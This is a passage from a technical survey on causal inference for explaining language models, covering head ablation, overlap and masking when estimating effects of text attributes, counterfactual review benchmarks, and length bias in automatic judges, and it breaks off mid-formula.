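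One model with 1,152 heads followed a misleading sentence placed before the question in 44.6% of cases. Switching off six selected heads cut this to 14.4%, while switching off six random heads cut it only to 40.8%. Without the selected heads, the model also got 3.6% of the clean questions it had previously answered correctly wrong. When the misleading sentence came just before the answer, switching off the selected heads reduced the share of cases in which the model followed it only from 98% to 70%. The main experiments don't include heads chosen by activity alone, so they don't show how the correlational approach would have performed.

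Zhu and colleagues also prove that swapping activations removes the confounding. The theorem assumes that the paired runs share the image and question, that hidden factors differ between them only because of the misleading sentence, and that the rest of the network works as before. The result then follows almost directly from what it means to set a variable, as it does when someone edits a model's input. They extend the result to switching a head off, arguing that any fixed value breaks the link with the hidden cause. That is true, but the size of the effect depends on the value chosen. Setting a head to zero removes everything it does, while restoring its clean activation removes only its response to the misleading sentence.

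The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the altered network is in a realistic state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often produce activations unlike any that occur naturally. Suppose a pair of activations always lies within a circle of radius r. Combining the first activation from one case with the second from another can give a point 1.41·r from the centre. Such unnatural activations are harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but they can also activate normally inactive pathways, and the measured effect is then weak evidence about normal behaviour. Permuting correlated features carries the same risk.

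The measured effect of changing one component may also depend on the state of the others. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) tested this in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* on a well-studied pair of heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model. In the median run, changing the first head altered the second head's effect by only 2.6% of its typical size. They regard this result as exploratory, and it covers only one connection in one model. Zhu and colleagues selected their heads one at a time but measured the final reduction in errors with all the selected heads switched off together, so that figure doesn't depend on the separate effects adding up.

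## Attributes of text: how much of the rest of the text to adjust for

An attribute of a text, such as its politeness, is not a direct input to a model, just as wing colour in a photograph is not. Changing the attribute means changing words, and most words contribute to several attributes. An analyst can rewrite the texts, or can compare existing texts that differ in the attribute and adjust for the rest of their content. Adjusting for too little of that content leaves confounding, but adjusting for the full text makes comparison impossible, because the full text determines whether the attribute is present.

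### Isolated and natural effects

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, divide a text into a focal attribute X, which is either present or absent, and everything else, Z. The *isolated effect* is the average change in readers' responses when X changes from 0 to 1 while Z keeps the same distribution:

Σ_z (E[Y | do(X = 1, Z = z)] − E[Y | do(X = 0, Z = z)]) · P*(z)

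The analyst chooses the target distribution P*. For the *natural effect*, Z instead varies as it normally does between texts with and without the attribute, so the natural effect includes the effects of everything that usually accompanies the attribute.

Suppose x1 records whether a product review is polite, x2 records whether it is detailed, and readers' average rating of the review is x1 + 3·x2. If the two attributes agree in 80% of reviews, as in the original two-input example, the natural effect of politeness is 2.8 and the isolated effect is 1. Both are causal effects. A shop choosing whether to display polite or impolite reviews will get the natural effect, while a reviewer deciding how to phrase a review needs the isolated effect.

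Lin and colleagues assume that each reader receives a text at random, as often happens when researchers hire people to label a dataset. This rules out confounders outside the text, such as readers' tastes, but not confounders inside it. If the outcome is the output of a model that sees only the text, there are no outside confounders. The definitions, the weights and the overlap problem still apply to such a model, but the estimates from readers' responses don't, because a model may respond to politeness differently from readers.

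Adjusting for the model's own internal representation of the text, by using it as Z, can remove the effect that the analyst wants to measure, because the representation is a mediator, like the pixels of a photograph. This is true even though the representation predicts the output very well.

### The whole corpus or only texts with the attribute

Lin and colleagues consider two choices of P*. One is the distribution of Z in the whole corpus. The other is its distribution among texts that have the attribute. With e(Z) for the probability that X = 1 given Z, the weights are:

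| | Target: whole corpus | Target: texts with the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Text has the attribute | 1 / e(Z) | 1 / P(X = 1) |
| Text lacks the attribute | 1 / (1 − e(Z)) | e(Z) / [(1 − e(Z)) · P(X = 1)] |

The target in the right-hand column needs less overlap. The texts with the attribute already have the right distribution, so only the texts without it need reweighting. If some kinds of text never have the attribute, e(Z) is 0 and they get a weight of 0. Estimating the effect over the whole corpus would require a counterpart with the attribute for each of these texts. Neither target can be estimated if some kinds of text always have the attribute.

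The weaker requirement does not guarantee smaller weights. In the review example, an impolite but detailed review gets a weight of 5 when the effect is estimated for the whole corpus and 8 when it is estimated for the polite reviews, and the mean squared weight rises from 6.25 to 8.5. The estimate under the weaker requirement also applies only to texts like those that already have the attribute.

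Lin and colleagues combine these weights with a regression in the usual doubly robust way, with a minus sign on the weights of texts that lack the attribute. Their only change is to average the regression's predicted differences over the target texts, which need not be the whole corpus.

### A representation that predicts too much

Nobody can record everything in Z, so analysts use a simplified representation instead, such as counts of words in certain categories, or an *embedding*, a list of several hundred numbers that a language model computes from the text. Lin and colleagues measure the quality of a representation in two ways:

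- *Fidelity*, σ², is the mean squared error of the regression that uses the representation.
- *Overlap*, ν², is the mean squared weight.

Smaller values of σ² and ν² are better, but reducing one often increases the other. A rich embedding predicts the response well, which reduces σ². It also tends to predict whether the text has the attribute, so e(Z) approaches 0 or 1 and ν² grows. *Text and Causal Inference* (2020), a review of methods that use text to remove confounding, cites a result by D'Amour and colleagues that strict overlap breaks down as the number of covariates grows. The review lists the consequences for text as an open problem.

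We can see the conflict in the review example if individual ratings also contain noise with a variance of 1:

| Representation of the rest of the text | σ² | ν² | Effective sample size | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.44 | 4 | 100% | 2.8 |
| x2 | 1 | 6.25 | 64% | 1 |
| x2 and a copy of x1 that is wrong in 1% of texts | 1 | 322 | 1% | 1 |

Adding x2 is worth the loss of precision because it removes the confounding. Adding the copy of x1 eliminates nearly all of the precision without removing any confounding or improving the regression. An embedding of the full text is likely to contain something like this copy.

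### How much bias an omission can cause

Lin and colleagues also bound the bias from whatever the representation omits. The bound comes from Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, who prove that this bias has a simple form. Let g and γ be the regression and weights that use the full rest of the text, and g_s and γ_s the versions that use the representation. Apart from its sign, the bias is the average of (g − g_s)·(γ − γ_s). An average product can't exceed the product of the root mean squares, so

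|bias|² ≤ E[(g − g_s)²] · E[(γ − γ_s)²]

Each factor compares something known with something unknown. The omitted properties would explain some share of the regression's remaining error, C_Y², so the left factor is σ²·C_Y². They would also increase the mean squared weight by some proportion, C_D², so the right factor is ν²·C_D². This gives

|bias|² ≤ σ² · ν² · C_Y² · C_D²

The data determine σ² and ν², but the analyst has to judge C_Y and C_D. An omitted property can cause bias only if it predicts both the response and the attribute.

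In the review example, suppose the representation is empty, so it omits detail (x2). Detail would explain 1.44 of the remaining variance of 2.44, so C_Y² = 0.59. Including it would raise the mean squared weight from 4 to 6.25, so C_D² = 0.5625. The bound is √(2.44 × 4 × 0.59 × 0.5625) = 1.8, which equals the actual bias, 2.8 − 1. The bound is exact here because the errors in the regression and the weights are perfectly correlated. In general it is a worst case, and an omitted property can predict both the attribute and the response without causing any bias.

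An analyst who finds C_D hard to judge can start from odds. For the whole-corpus target, Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that if the omitted properties change the odds of the attribute by at most a factor of Λ, then

C_D² ≤ (Λ − 1)² / Λ · (1 − 3/ν²)

Knowing that a review is detailed raises the odds that it is polite from 1:1 to 4:1. With Λ = 4 and ν² = 4, the formula gives 0.5625, which is the true value.

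The *robustness value* is |estimate| / (σν). The estimate can have the wrong sign only if C_Y·C_D is at least this large. The robustness value is 0.90 for the estimate of 2.8 in the table, 0.40 for the correct estimate that uses x2, and 0.06 when the representation also contains the copy of x1. The most biased estimate has the highest robustness value because confounding made the estimate larger. Lin and colleagues use robustness values to compare representations, but a higher value shows only that reversing the sign would take a larger C_Y·C_D, not that the estimate is closer to the truth.

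### Amazon reviews and weight-loss drugs

Lin and colleagues tested their method on 5,000 Amazon reviews with simulated counts of "helpful" votes. The simulated count depended on whether a review contained words from each of ten categories, such as "home" or "netspeak" (internet slang). They estimated the effect of one category at a time, adjusting for between two and all nine of the others.

When the votes were a linear function of the categories, the estimates generally got closer to the true effect as more categories were adjusted for, although for several categories they improved only after about five adjustment categories. Fidelity improved, overlap worsened slightly, and the robustness value rose. When the function was nonlinear, the robustness value for internet slang stayed about level up to six categories and then fell sharply. The estimate also began to move away from the true effect,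 though the confidence interval still contained it. These are mild tests of overlap because nine yes-or-no categories contain far less information about a text than an embedding does.

The other test used 5,060 Reddit posts by people who had taken one of two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide or tirzepatide. The outcome was whether the writer had lost more than 5% of their starting weight. Lin and colleagues compared their estimates with the effect found in a clinical trial of 5 mg of tirzepatide against 1 mg of semaglutide. They tried 11 representations of the posts, and every confidence interval contained both the trial's effect and zero, so the test could not show which representation was best.

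The overlap measure was still informative. It showed much worse overlap for MPNet, an embedding designed to represent whole sentences, than for any other representation. Compressing MPNet to 200 dimensions improved overlap, barely changed fidelity, and moved the effect estimate inside the trial's confidence interval. For several other representations, the estimate of ν² was negative, which is impossible for a mean square and leaves the robustness value undefined.

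SenteCon-Empath, the representation whose estimate came closest to the trial's, scores a text on named categories with the help of a language model. It also had one of the two highest robustness values. To interpret that value, Lin and colleagues measured how much explanatory power the representation lost when they removed a relevant category, such as exercise or healing. Bias from an omission of that size would not have made the estimate negative. But this check covers only the point estimate, and the confidence interval already included zero.

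The drug test also differs from the problem the method addresses because the drug affected the writer's body, not a reader's response to the post. Randomly assigning texts to readers therefore doesn't help. The posts would instead have to record every reason people took one drug rather than the other. People can also report their weight loss in the same post, and adjusting for that report means adjusting for the outcome. The participants in the trial had type 2 diabetes, so the effect in the trial may not apply to Reddit users.

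### Masking the words that define the attribute

Lin and colleagues consider overlap a reasonable assumption because every representation is incomplete and so cannot determine the attribute. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) shows that this is too optimistic when particular words define the attribute. If "loved" makes a review positive and "hated" makes it negative, an embedding can lose most of the review's content and still determine whether the review is positive or negative.

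They prove a limit on overlap in such cases. If R is the error rate of the best possible classifier that predicts the attribute from the representation, then at most a share R/α of texts have propensities between α and 1 − α. In the last row of the review table, R is 1%, so at most 10% of reviews can have propensities between 0.1 and 0.9, and in fact none do. A low error rate doesn't always mean that the representation is at fault, since genuine confounders may also predict the attribute well.

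Their remedy is to remove the defining words before building the representation. This preserves overlap if the remaining text carries no information about the attribute beyond what the true confounders carry. The propensity for a given representation is then an average of true propensities, so if those all lie between 0.2 and 0.8, it does too.

They tested this on simulated documents made up of 20 topics, two of which defined the attribute. The true effect was 0.5. The table gives averages over 1,000 simulations for the doubly robust estimator.

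| Adjustment | Propensities outside 0.1–0.9 | Bias | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.110 | 0.0146 |
| Topics learned from the full text | 99.98% | 0.020 | 0.0070 |
| Topics learned after masking | 1.7% | 0.009 | 0.0030 |
| Full-text topics with the attribute erased | 0.02% | 0.110 | 0.0146 |

The last row uses LEACE, a method that removes all linear information about a concept from a representation. It gives excellent overlap but does not improve on the unadjusted comparison, so good overlap is not evidence that an adjustment works. LEACE fails here because confounders predict the attribute by definition, and erasing everything that predicts the attribute also erases the confounders.

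For language models, deleting words would disrupt the context, so Neubrander and colleagues replace them with a placeholder. They train DistilBERT, a small language model, on the masked texts and then apply it to the original ones. Applying it to masked texts could bring the problem back, because the placeholders might show which texts have the attribute. During training, they penalise propensities outside the range 0.1 to 0.9.

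They used about 13,500 texts from Amazon, each combining the reviews of one product, with positive or negative sentiment as the attribute and simulated outcomes. One competitor was TextCause, by Reid Pryzant and colleagues, which learns a representation that predicts the outcome without also training it to predict the attribute. Another was the method that Gui and Veitch proposed in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022). It reduces each text to two numbers, the predicted outcomes with and without the attribute, and estimates propensities from those alone. This should discard information that reveals the attribute but doesn't affect the outcome. The results for a yes-or-no outcome with strong confounding were:

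| Method | Propensities within 0.1–0.9 | Bias | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | – | 0.235 | 0.055 |
| TextCause | – | 0.237 | 0.057 |
| Gui and Veitch, extreme propensities trimmed | 2% | 0.049 | 0.028 |
| Masking and penalty | 98% | 0.100 | 0.012 |
| Masking only | 27% | 0.052 | 0.005 |
| Penalty only | 79% | 0.144 | 0.022 |

Masking clearly helps, but adding the penalty doubled the bias here. One likely reason is that 87% of the texts were positive, so the average propensity should be about 0.87. Keeping nearly all propensities below 0.9 then prevents genuine confounders from raising them much. With a continuous outcome and strong confounding, the penalty reduced the absolute bias from 0.160 to 0.067, so whether it helps depends on the setting.

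The comparison with Gui and Veitch's method is also less clear than it looks, because Neubrander and colleagues estimated the two methods' propensities with different kinds of model. They report that at least 85% of the propensities for Gui and Veitch's method were exactly 0 or 1, but they estimated those with a random forest, which can return exactly 0 or 1. They estimated the propensities for their own method with a neural network, which practically never returns either value.

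### What masking may remove

Masking assumes that the words that define the attribute convey nothing else. A word like "defective" may count as negative sentiment, but it also reports a fault that would put buyers off however politely the reviewer described it. Masking the word keeps the adjustment from accounting for the fault. Neubrander and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that applying the model to the original text reduces it without eliminating it. Their simulations can't show how serious the problem is because they extracted the confounders from the masked text, so no confounder depended on a masked word.

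Masking can also remove too little. If reviewers who write "hated" usually also write "refund", the text left after masking "hated" still indicates the attribute. "Refund" should be masked too if asking for a refund is part of what makes the review negative, but not if it is a separate property of the review. The method also needs a list of defining words, which is easier to produce for sentiment than for politeness or humour.

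Neubrander and colleagues applied masking to 8,000 complaints about financial companies to test whether hedged language affects the chance of a timely response. Hedged complaints received timely responses 3.3 percentage points less often than confident ones. After masking and adjustment, the difference was 0.6 points (95% confidence interval −3.5 to 2.3). They conclude that hedging has no effect, but the interval includes the unadjusted difference. They had also paired each complaint that got a late response with a similar one that got a timely response, which makes the two groups' language more alike and may itself have pushed the estimate towards zero.

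### Learning a summary from the model that wrote the text

In *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Imai and Nakamura (2024) keep the defining words and try to learn a summary of the text that omits the attribute. A language model writes the texts, or repeats existing texts word for word, and the researchers record its internal representation of each one. For Llama 3, which they use, this representation can be a list of 4,096 numbers. Adjusting for the whole list would destroy overlap, because the list determines the text and therefore the attribute.

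They instead train a neural network to compress the list into a *deconfounder*, a short summary that keeps everything that helps predict the response once the attribute is known. The network has separate outputs for texts with and without the attribute, so encoding the attribute in the summary would not improve the predictions. They estimate propensities from the summary only after this training, then apply the usual doubly robust formula.

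The approach needs three further assumptions:

- *Random prompts*: the researchers assign prompts to readers at random.
- *Deterministic decoding*: the model always produces the same text from the same internal representation, which most language models allow.
- *Separability*: someone could change the attribute without changing any other property that affects the response, and those other properties don't determine the attribute.

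Separability is the most demanding assumption. Imai and Nakamura study how a military background affects voters' ratings of political candidates, using ratings by 1,886 voters of biographies from a pool of 1,246. If voters value leadership experience, and military service counts as such experience, then adding a military background also changes the candidate's leadership experience, which violates separability. Propensities near 0 or 1 can reveal some violations, but they can't show whether a property is a confounder or a consequence of the attribute. Imai and Nakamura find that a military background affects ratings on average. In simulations based on these biographies, their method had less bias than the methods of Pryzant and colleagues and of Gui and Veitch. *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (2025) extends the approach to images,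 and to texts that are confounders instead of treatments.

Researchers disagree about whether the training should also reward predicting the attribute. Imai and Nakamura argue that it should not, because the representation would then encode the attribute and overlap would fail. Neubrander and colleagues include this reward because the representation may not retain the confounders without it. They point to TextCause, which didn't include the reward and did no better than an unadjusted comparison. In theory, predicting the response is enough, since a property that doesn't affect the response can't confound the estimate. In a limited sample, however, a network may miss a property that affects the response weakly but predicts the attribute strongly. Neubrander and colleagues did not test Imai and Nakamura's method, so their results don't settle the question.

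### Changing the question

Another way to avoid the overlap problem is to study a less extreme change. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, give each text a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly it shows a feature, such as the share of raters who would call a course description formal. They compare two reweighted versions of the corpus. Among descriptions with the same content and context, one version gives more weight to those with high scores and the other to those with low scores.

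Suppose that half of a set of comparable descriptions score 0.9 and half score 0.1. The "formal" version then contains 90% high-scoring descriptions and the "informal" version 10%. If high-scoring descriptions attract 10 more students than low-scoring ones, the contrast is 0.8 × 10 = 8. No description needs a very large weight, because both versions include every description. But if all comparable descriptions have the same score, the two versions are identical and the contrast is zero. As with total explainability, a small contrast doesn't prove that the feature has little effect.

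Wibisono and Wang also let an algorithm search for the feature with the largest effect instead of choosing one in advance. To make the search practical, they hold the same properties, usually the text's content, fixed for every candidate feature. This assumes that, among texts with the same content and context, a feature's score is on average unrelated to all other properties. If formal descriptions also tend to be longer, the result is the combined effect of formality and length, which is closer to a natural effect than to an isolated one.

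None of these methods adjusts for unrecorded causes outside the text. You, Jiang and Zheng (2026), in *Causal Value Attribution of Marketing Labels in LLM-Generated Ads*, try to infer some of them. They study 29,177 cosmetics advertisements that a language model wrote from labels chosen by marketers, such as "long-wear". A large budget might lead marketers to choose several labels together and also raise engagement with the advertisement. Following Wang and Blei (2019), the researchers infer such shared causes from the labels that tend to occur together. A cause that affects only one label cannot be inferred this way, so they bound its influence instead.

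This requires that the labels be independent of one another once the hidden causes are known. Marketers may break this condition by choosing labels because they go well together. Overlap can fail again if the labels reveal the hidden cause almost exactly, because few advertisements with the same hidden cause will then have different labels.

In a field experiment, label combinations that the method recommended got 32.7% more engagement than control combinations and performed about as well as those chosen by experts. This is good evidence that the recommendations are useful. The experiment compared whole combinations, so it didn't test the estimated effects of individual labels.

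## Restaurant reviews: testing estimated effects against rewritten texts

It is hard to check the estimated effect of a text's attribute, because analysts rarely have a second copy of the text in which only that attribute differs. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, paid crowdworkers to write such copies of 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants from the booking site OpenTable. In each copy, the workers tried to change only one aspect of the review (food, service, ambiance or noise). The originals and copies totalled 15,089 texts. Five people labelled each aspect of each text as positive, negative or unknown, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars.

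### One review in two versions

One original review reads "The food was average, but the service was terrible." Three of the five annotators labelled its food as negative, and the majority gave the review two stars. The edited version replaces "average" with "above average". All five annotators labelled its food as positive, and the majority rating rose to three stars. The mean rating rose less, from 2.4 to 2.8.

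Those figures describe readers. The effect on a classifier that predicts the rating comes from running it on both versions:

individual concept effect = f(edited text) − f(original text)

Here f is the classifier's list of probabilities for one to five stars. The effect is f for the edited text minus f for the original, which is the single-text version of the causal concept effect that Goyal and colleagues defined for images. If the probabilities are (0.3, 0.5, 0.2, 0, 0) for the original and (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.1, 0) for the edit, the effect is (−0.2, −0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0).

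An explanation method has to estimate this effect without seeing the edited text. Its error is the distance between its estimate and the actual effect, averaged over all pairs of texts. Abraham and colleagues use three distances. Cosine distance compares only the directions of the two effects, the norm difference compares only their sizes, and L2 (ordinary straight-line distance) depends on both. Two bad estimates for the example show the difference:

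| Estimate | Cosine | Norm difference | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the true effect | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| True size, opposite direction | 2 | 0 | 0.85 |

The average effects on readers and on a classifier can also differ. Changing a review's description of the food from negative to positive raised readers' ratings by 1.84 stars and the predictions of BERT, an early language model trained for this task, by 1.90. The same change for service raised them by 0.98 and 1.42. Abraham and colleagues call the two sets of effects well aligned, but BERT seems to have relied on service more than readers did.

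### The first results

Three of the tested methods are versions of ones described earlier. The first is the observational difference in the classifier's output, and the second is an outcome regression on the four aspect labels. The third, intended as a simple baseline, picks a random real review with the new aspect value and the same labels for the other three aspects.

The other four work on a model's internal representation. Besides TCAV, they are ConceptSHAP, which computes Shapley values for aspects, INLP, which erases linear information about an aspect, and CausaLM, which trains a new version of the model that lacks information about it. The errors for BERT were:

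| Method | Cosine | Norm difference | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Observational difference | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Outcome regression | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Random review with matching labels | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |

Abraham and colleagues called these results "starkly negative" because most of the published methods could not beat the baseline, even on a task as simple as sentiment. TCAV and ConceptSHAP did no better than chance at predicting the direction of an effect. But the comparison was somewhat uneven, because the baseline and the regression used both the new value of the aspect and predicted labels for the other aspects, while the four representation methods had neither.

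These figures are now history. The classifiers were small models from 2019 or earlier, and later methods soon cut the errors substantially.

### Matching as a form of weighting

The baseline is a simple form of *matching*, which pairs each case with a similar one that has the other feature value. Matching is closely related to weighting, as the two-input example with 100 cases shows. To estimate the average output with x1 set to 1, we match each case with x1 = 0 to one with x1 = 1 and the same x2. The 10 cases with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 are matched to 40 others, so on average each counts five times, once for itself and four times as a partner. Inverse probability weighting gives them the same weight of 5. Matching therefore also depends on overlap, and it gives rare kinds of cases as much influence as weighting does.

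Labels for four aspects leave out most of a review. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, instead train a language model to represent reviews so that good matches lie close together. For each training review, they collect four kinds of text:

- rewrites by ChatGPT that change only the chosen aspect
- real reviews with the new value of that aspect and the same values of the others
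- rewrites that change a different aspect
- real reviews that differ in the other aspects

Training places the first kind closest to the original review and the last kind farthest away. To explain a prediction, the method finds the closest real reviews with the new aspect value and compares the classifier's output on them with its output on the original.

Gat and colleagues compared this with asking a language model to rewrite the review each time. The errors below are averages over the three distances, five classifiers and 24 changes of aspect.

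| Source of the comparison text | Error, one text | Error, average of ten | Seconds for 100 reviews, one text each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random review with the new value | 0.66 | 0.54 | – |
| Match on propensity score | 0.70 | 0.57 | – |
| Match on aspect labels | 0.58 | 0.49 | 1.95 |
| Match on learned representation | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| ChatGPT rewrite | 0.32 | 0.29 | 245 |
| Rewrite by a small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 | 84 |

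Rewriting was far more accurate than matching, but far slower. Part of the time gap arises because the rewriting times were calculated by multiplying the time for one review by 100, and parallel requests would shorten them. For a single review, matching took 0.03 seconds and ChatGPT took 2.45 seconds.

The learned representation beat label matching by only 0.03 when both averaged ten reviews. Averaging mattered more, since ten random reviews gave a lower error (0.54) than one review matched on labels (0.58). Matching on the propensity score did worse than choosing at random, probably because Gat and colleagues predicted the score from the full text, which reveals the aspect. When they added the human edits to the pool of candidates, the error with one match fell to 0.09. This method therefore seems to be limited more by a lack of good candidates than by its ability to recognise them.

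### When a match gives the right effect

Gat and colleagues prove that rewrites and matches rank the average effects of different changes correctly if their errors average to zero. The result follows almost directly from this assumption. If a rewriter usually makes a review more cheerful when it makes the description of the food more positive, its errors do not average to zero. Comparing two rewrites, instead of a rewrite and the original, can cancel some of these side effects.

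For matching, the assumption requires that the adjustment set satisfy the back-door criterion and that candidates have the same values as the original for every variable in the set. In the causal diagram that Gat and colleagues assume, the set consists of the other three aspects. The star rating must be left out because it is affected by the aspects.

Writing style and length are not in the set, so they can bias the estimate of an average effect if they are related to the aspects. They matter for the effect on a single review even if they are unrelated to the aspects, because the ideal comparison text would have the same author.

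### Causal proxy models

Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, train a copy of the classifier on two tasks. Given a real review, the copy has to reproduce the original classifier's output. Given the same review plus a marker such as "service becomes positive", it has to reproduce the original classifier's output on an approximate counterfactual, a text that stands in for the altered review. After training, the copy needs only the review and the marker, so there is no need to find or write a comparison text each time.

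A second version reserves part of the copy's internal state for each aspect instead of using a marker. To change an aspect's value, it replaces that part with the corresponding state from another review that has the new value. The copy can then produce the right output only if it stores information about the aspect there.

The approximate counterfactuals were either human edits or real reviews with matching labels. For BERT, the best earlier method had an L2 error of 0.74. The marker version reduced this to 0.63 with matched reviews and 0.45 with human edits. Adding the same texts to the training data of an outcome regression barely helped, so the gain seems to come from training the copy to imitate how the classifier responds to changes.

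Some of the gain from human edits may come from learning how these crowdworkers edit, because the same people could contribute to both the training and the test texts. Proxy models must also be retrained for every classifier, while a match or a rewrite can be reused. Wu and colleagues suggest replacing the original classifier with its proxy, which predicted ratings about as well and was easier to explain.

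### Edits that change too much

All these errors are calculated on the assumption that the human edits are correct. One pair consists of "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" In the dataset, this counts as a change in ambiance from negative to unknown. Readers gave the first version one star and the second mostly five, although this kind of change raised ratings by only 0.91 stars on average. An explanation that correctly estimated the effect of ambiance alone would have a large error on this pair.

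For 176 cases, the dataset has two independent edits of the same review with the same goal. Abraham and colleagues found that in most pairs, the two majority ratings differed by at most one star, and concluded that this variation has no major impact. But one star is more than the 0.72-star average effect of changing a review's opinion of the restaurant's noise level from negative to positive. The variation matters less for comparing methods than for judging how close any method comes to perfect.

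The test is also narrow. The reviews are short, the aspects often appear in separate phrases, and no aspect is assumed to affect another. Rewriting also performed best on a second benchmark, which Gat and colleagues built from tweets that vary in the writer's age, gender and job. But GPT-4 wrote the reference texts for that benchmark, which probably favours rewriting by the closely related ChatGPT.

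### Texts generated from a known causal model

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks based on human edits give higher scores to methods that imitate human editors. They instead generate texts from causal models they wrote. Equations with random noise determine attributes such as a nurse's gender, department and seniority. GPT-4o then writes a text from those attributes, a template and some background facts about the person.

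To create a counterfactual, they change one attribute and keep the noise, template and background facts. They recalculate every attribute that depends on the changed one, and GPT-4o writes the text again with no randomness in its choice of words. For example, the equation for a nurse's department is

department = 0.5·gender + 0.4·race + 0.4 + noise, rounded to a whole number from 0 to 3

In one example, the nurse is an African American man (gender 1, race 0) in a psychiatric department (2). A noise value of 0.8 would give 1.7, which rounds to 2. Changing his gender to female (0) gives 1.2, which rounds to 1 (intensive care), so the counterfactual text describes a woman in intensive care. Comparing it with the original text measures the total effect of gender, including the part that passes through the department, whereas the edits in CEBaB hold the other aspects fixed.

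The three datasets contain interviews with nurses (to predict workplace violence), posts about symptoms (to predict a disease) and personal statements (to predict an applicant's quality). The ranking of methods was almost the reverse of the one for restaurant reviews. Error sizes can't be compared between columns because the texts, classifiers and number of matches differ.

| Method | Error on restaurant reviews | Error on generated texts |
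|---|---|---|
| Rewrite by a language model | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Match on predicted labels | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Match on a general text representation | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Match on a representation trained to predict the outcome | 0.53 | 0.34 |

Toker and colleagues attribute the failure of rewriting to a mismatch between a language model's assumptions and the process that generated the texts. This is plausible, but the mismatch also makes the test hard for rewriting to pass. The rewriter, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had information on which attributes depend on the changed one but not the equations, so it could not predict that this nurse would move to intensive care. The matched texts came from the same equations and writer as the correct answers. Someone who only wants to know how a classifier reacts to a change of wording does not need the equations.

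The choice of prompt cannot explain the result. Toker and colleagues tested four prompts on the personal statements and chose one that lets dependent attributes vary, which they call the best. In their figures, telling the rewriter to keep all other attributes fixed did slightly better (0.54 against 0.57), but this difference is much smaller than the gap to the best matching method.

The best matching method also did not work equally well for all classifiers. It matched texts using representations from DeBERTa, a small language model, trained to predict the outcome. Its error was 0.16 when the classifier was another DeBERTa model trained on the same task, but 0.48 for GPT-4o, where the other matching methods had errors between 0.52 and 0.59. On restaurant reviews, a similar method was hardly better than picking random reviews with the new value (0.53 against 0.54). This may be because such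 a representation partly encodes the predicted rating. The closest review with worse food would then often have a similar rating, which makes the effect of food look too small.

### How language models respond to personal details

The generated pairs also show how much each attribute affects a model's output. Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in the output probabilities and compare the total with the attribute's effect on the real label in the equations. Qwen-2.5, a small model, was trained on the generated texts, while GPT-4o was not.

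| Changed attribute | Effect in the equations | Qwen-2.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's race | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Applicant's gender | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Applicant's age | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Nurse's race | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Nurse's gender | 1.27 | 1.31 | 0.59 |
| Nurse's age | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.30 |

The paper suggests that GPT-4o reacts weakly to demographic details because OpenAI trained it to. There is little evidence for this. GPT-4o had never seen the invented equations, so it had no reason to follow them. It also reacted less than the trained models to some symptoms, such as general weakness, and reacted more strongly to a nurse's race than any other model tested did. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these results may not hold for current models.

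People can also ask a language model which details influenced its answer. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) tests these explanations by changing details of a question and estimating how much each detail affects the model's answers, with a 90% credible interval. It then compares these estimates with the effects that the model's explanations imply.

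## Length and style in automatic judges and reward models

An *automatic judge* is a language model that compares or grades other models' answers. A *reward model* gives each answer a number, which developers use to train a language model. Both tend to give higher scores to longer answers. But longer answers often contain more useful information, so comparing the scores of long and short answers doesn't show how much length itself affects the score. The same problem arises with formatting and a cheerful tone.

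The right adjustment depends on the question. Someone comparing two language models might ask which one the judge would prefer if their answers were equally long. The choice of model is then the cause, and length is a mediator because the model determines how long its answers are. Someone auditing the judge would ask how its score would change if the same answer were longer. In that case, length is the cause and the answer's content is a confounder. Researchers have mostly compared models using regression and audited judges by rewriting answers.

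### A win rate at equal length

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. The model under test and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, both respond to each instruction, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average probability is the model's win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit a logistic regression to these judgments. The log-odds that model m beats baseline b on instruction x are

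(θ_m − θ_b) + φ·tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)·γ_x

- The *model term*, θ_m − θ_b, is the general advantage of one model over the other.
- The *length term* uses the difference in length between the two answers, ΔL, divided by its standard deviation, s. The tanh function levels off, so extra length matters less and less. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the judgments follow length.
- The *instruction term* allows for some instructions being harder than others (γ_x) and for models differing in how much this affects them. It makes the estimates more precise.

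The length-controlled win rate is the regression's prediction with ΔL set to zero:

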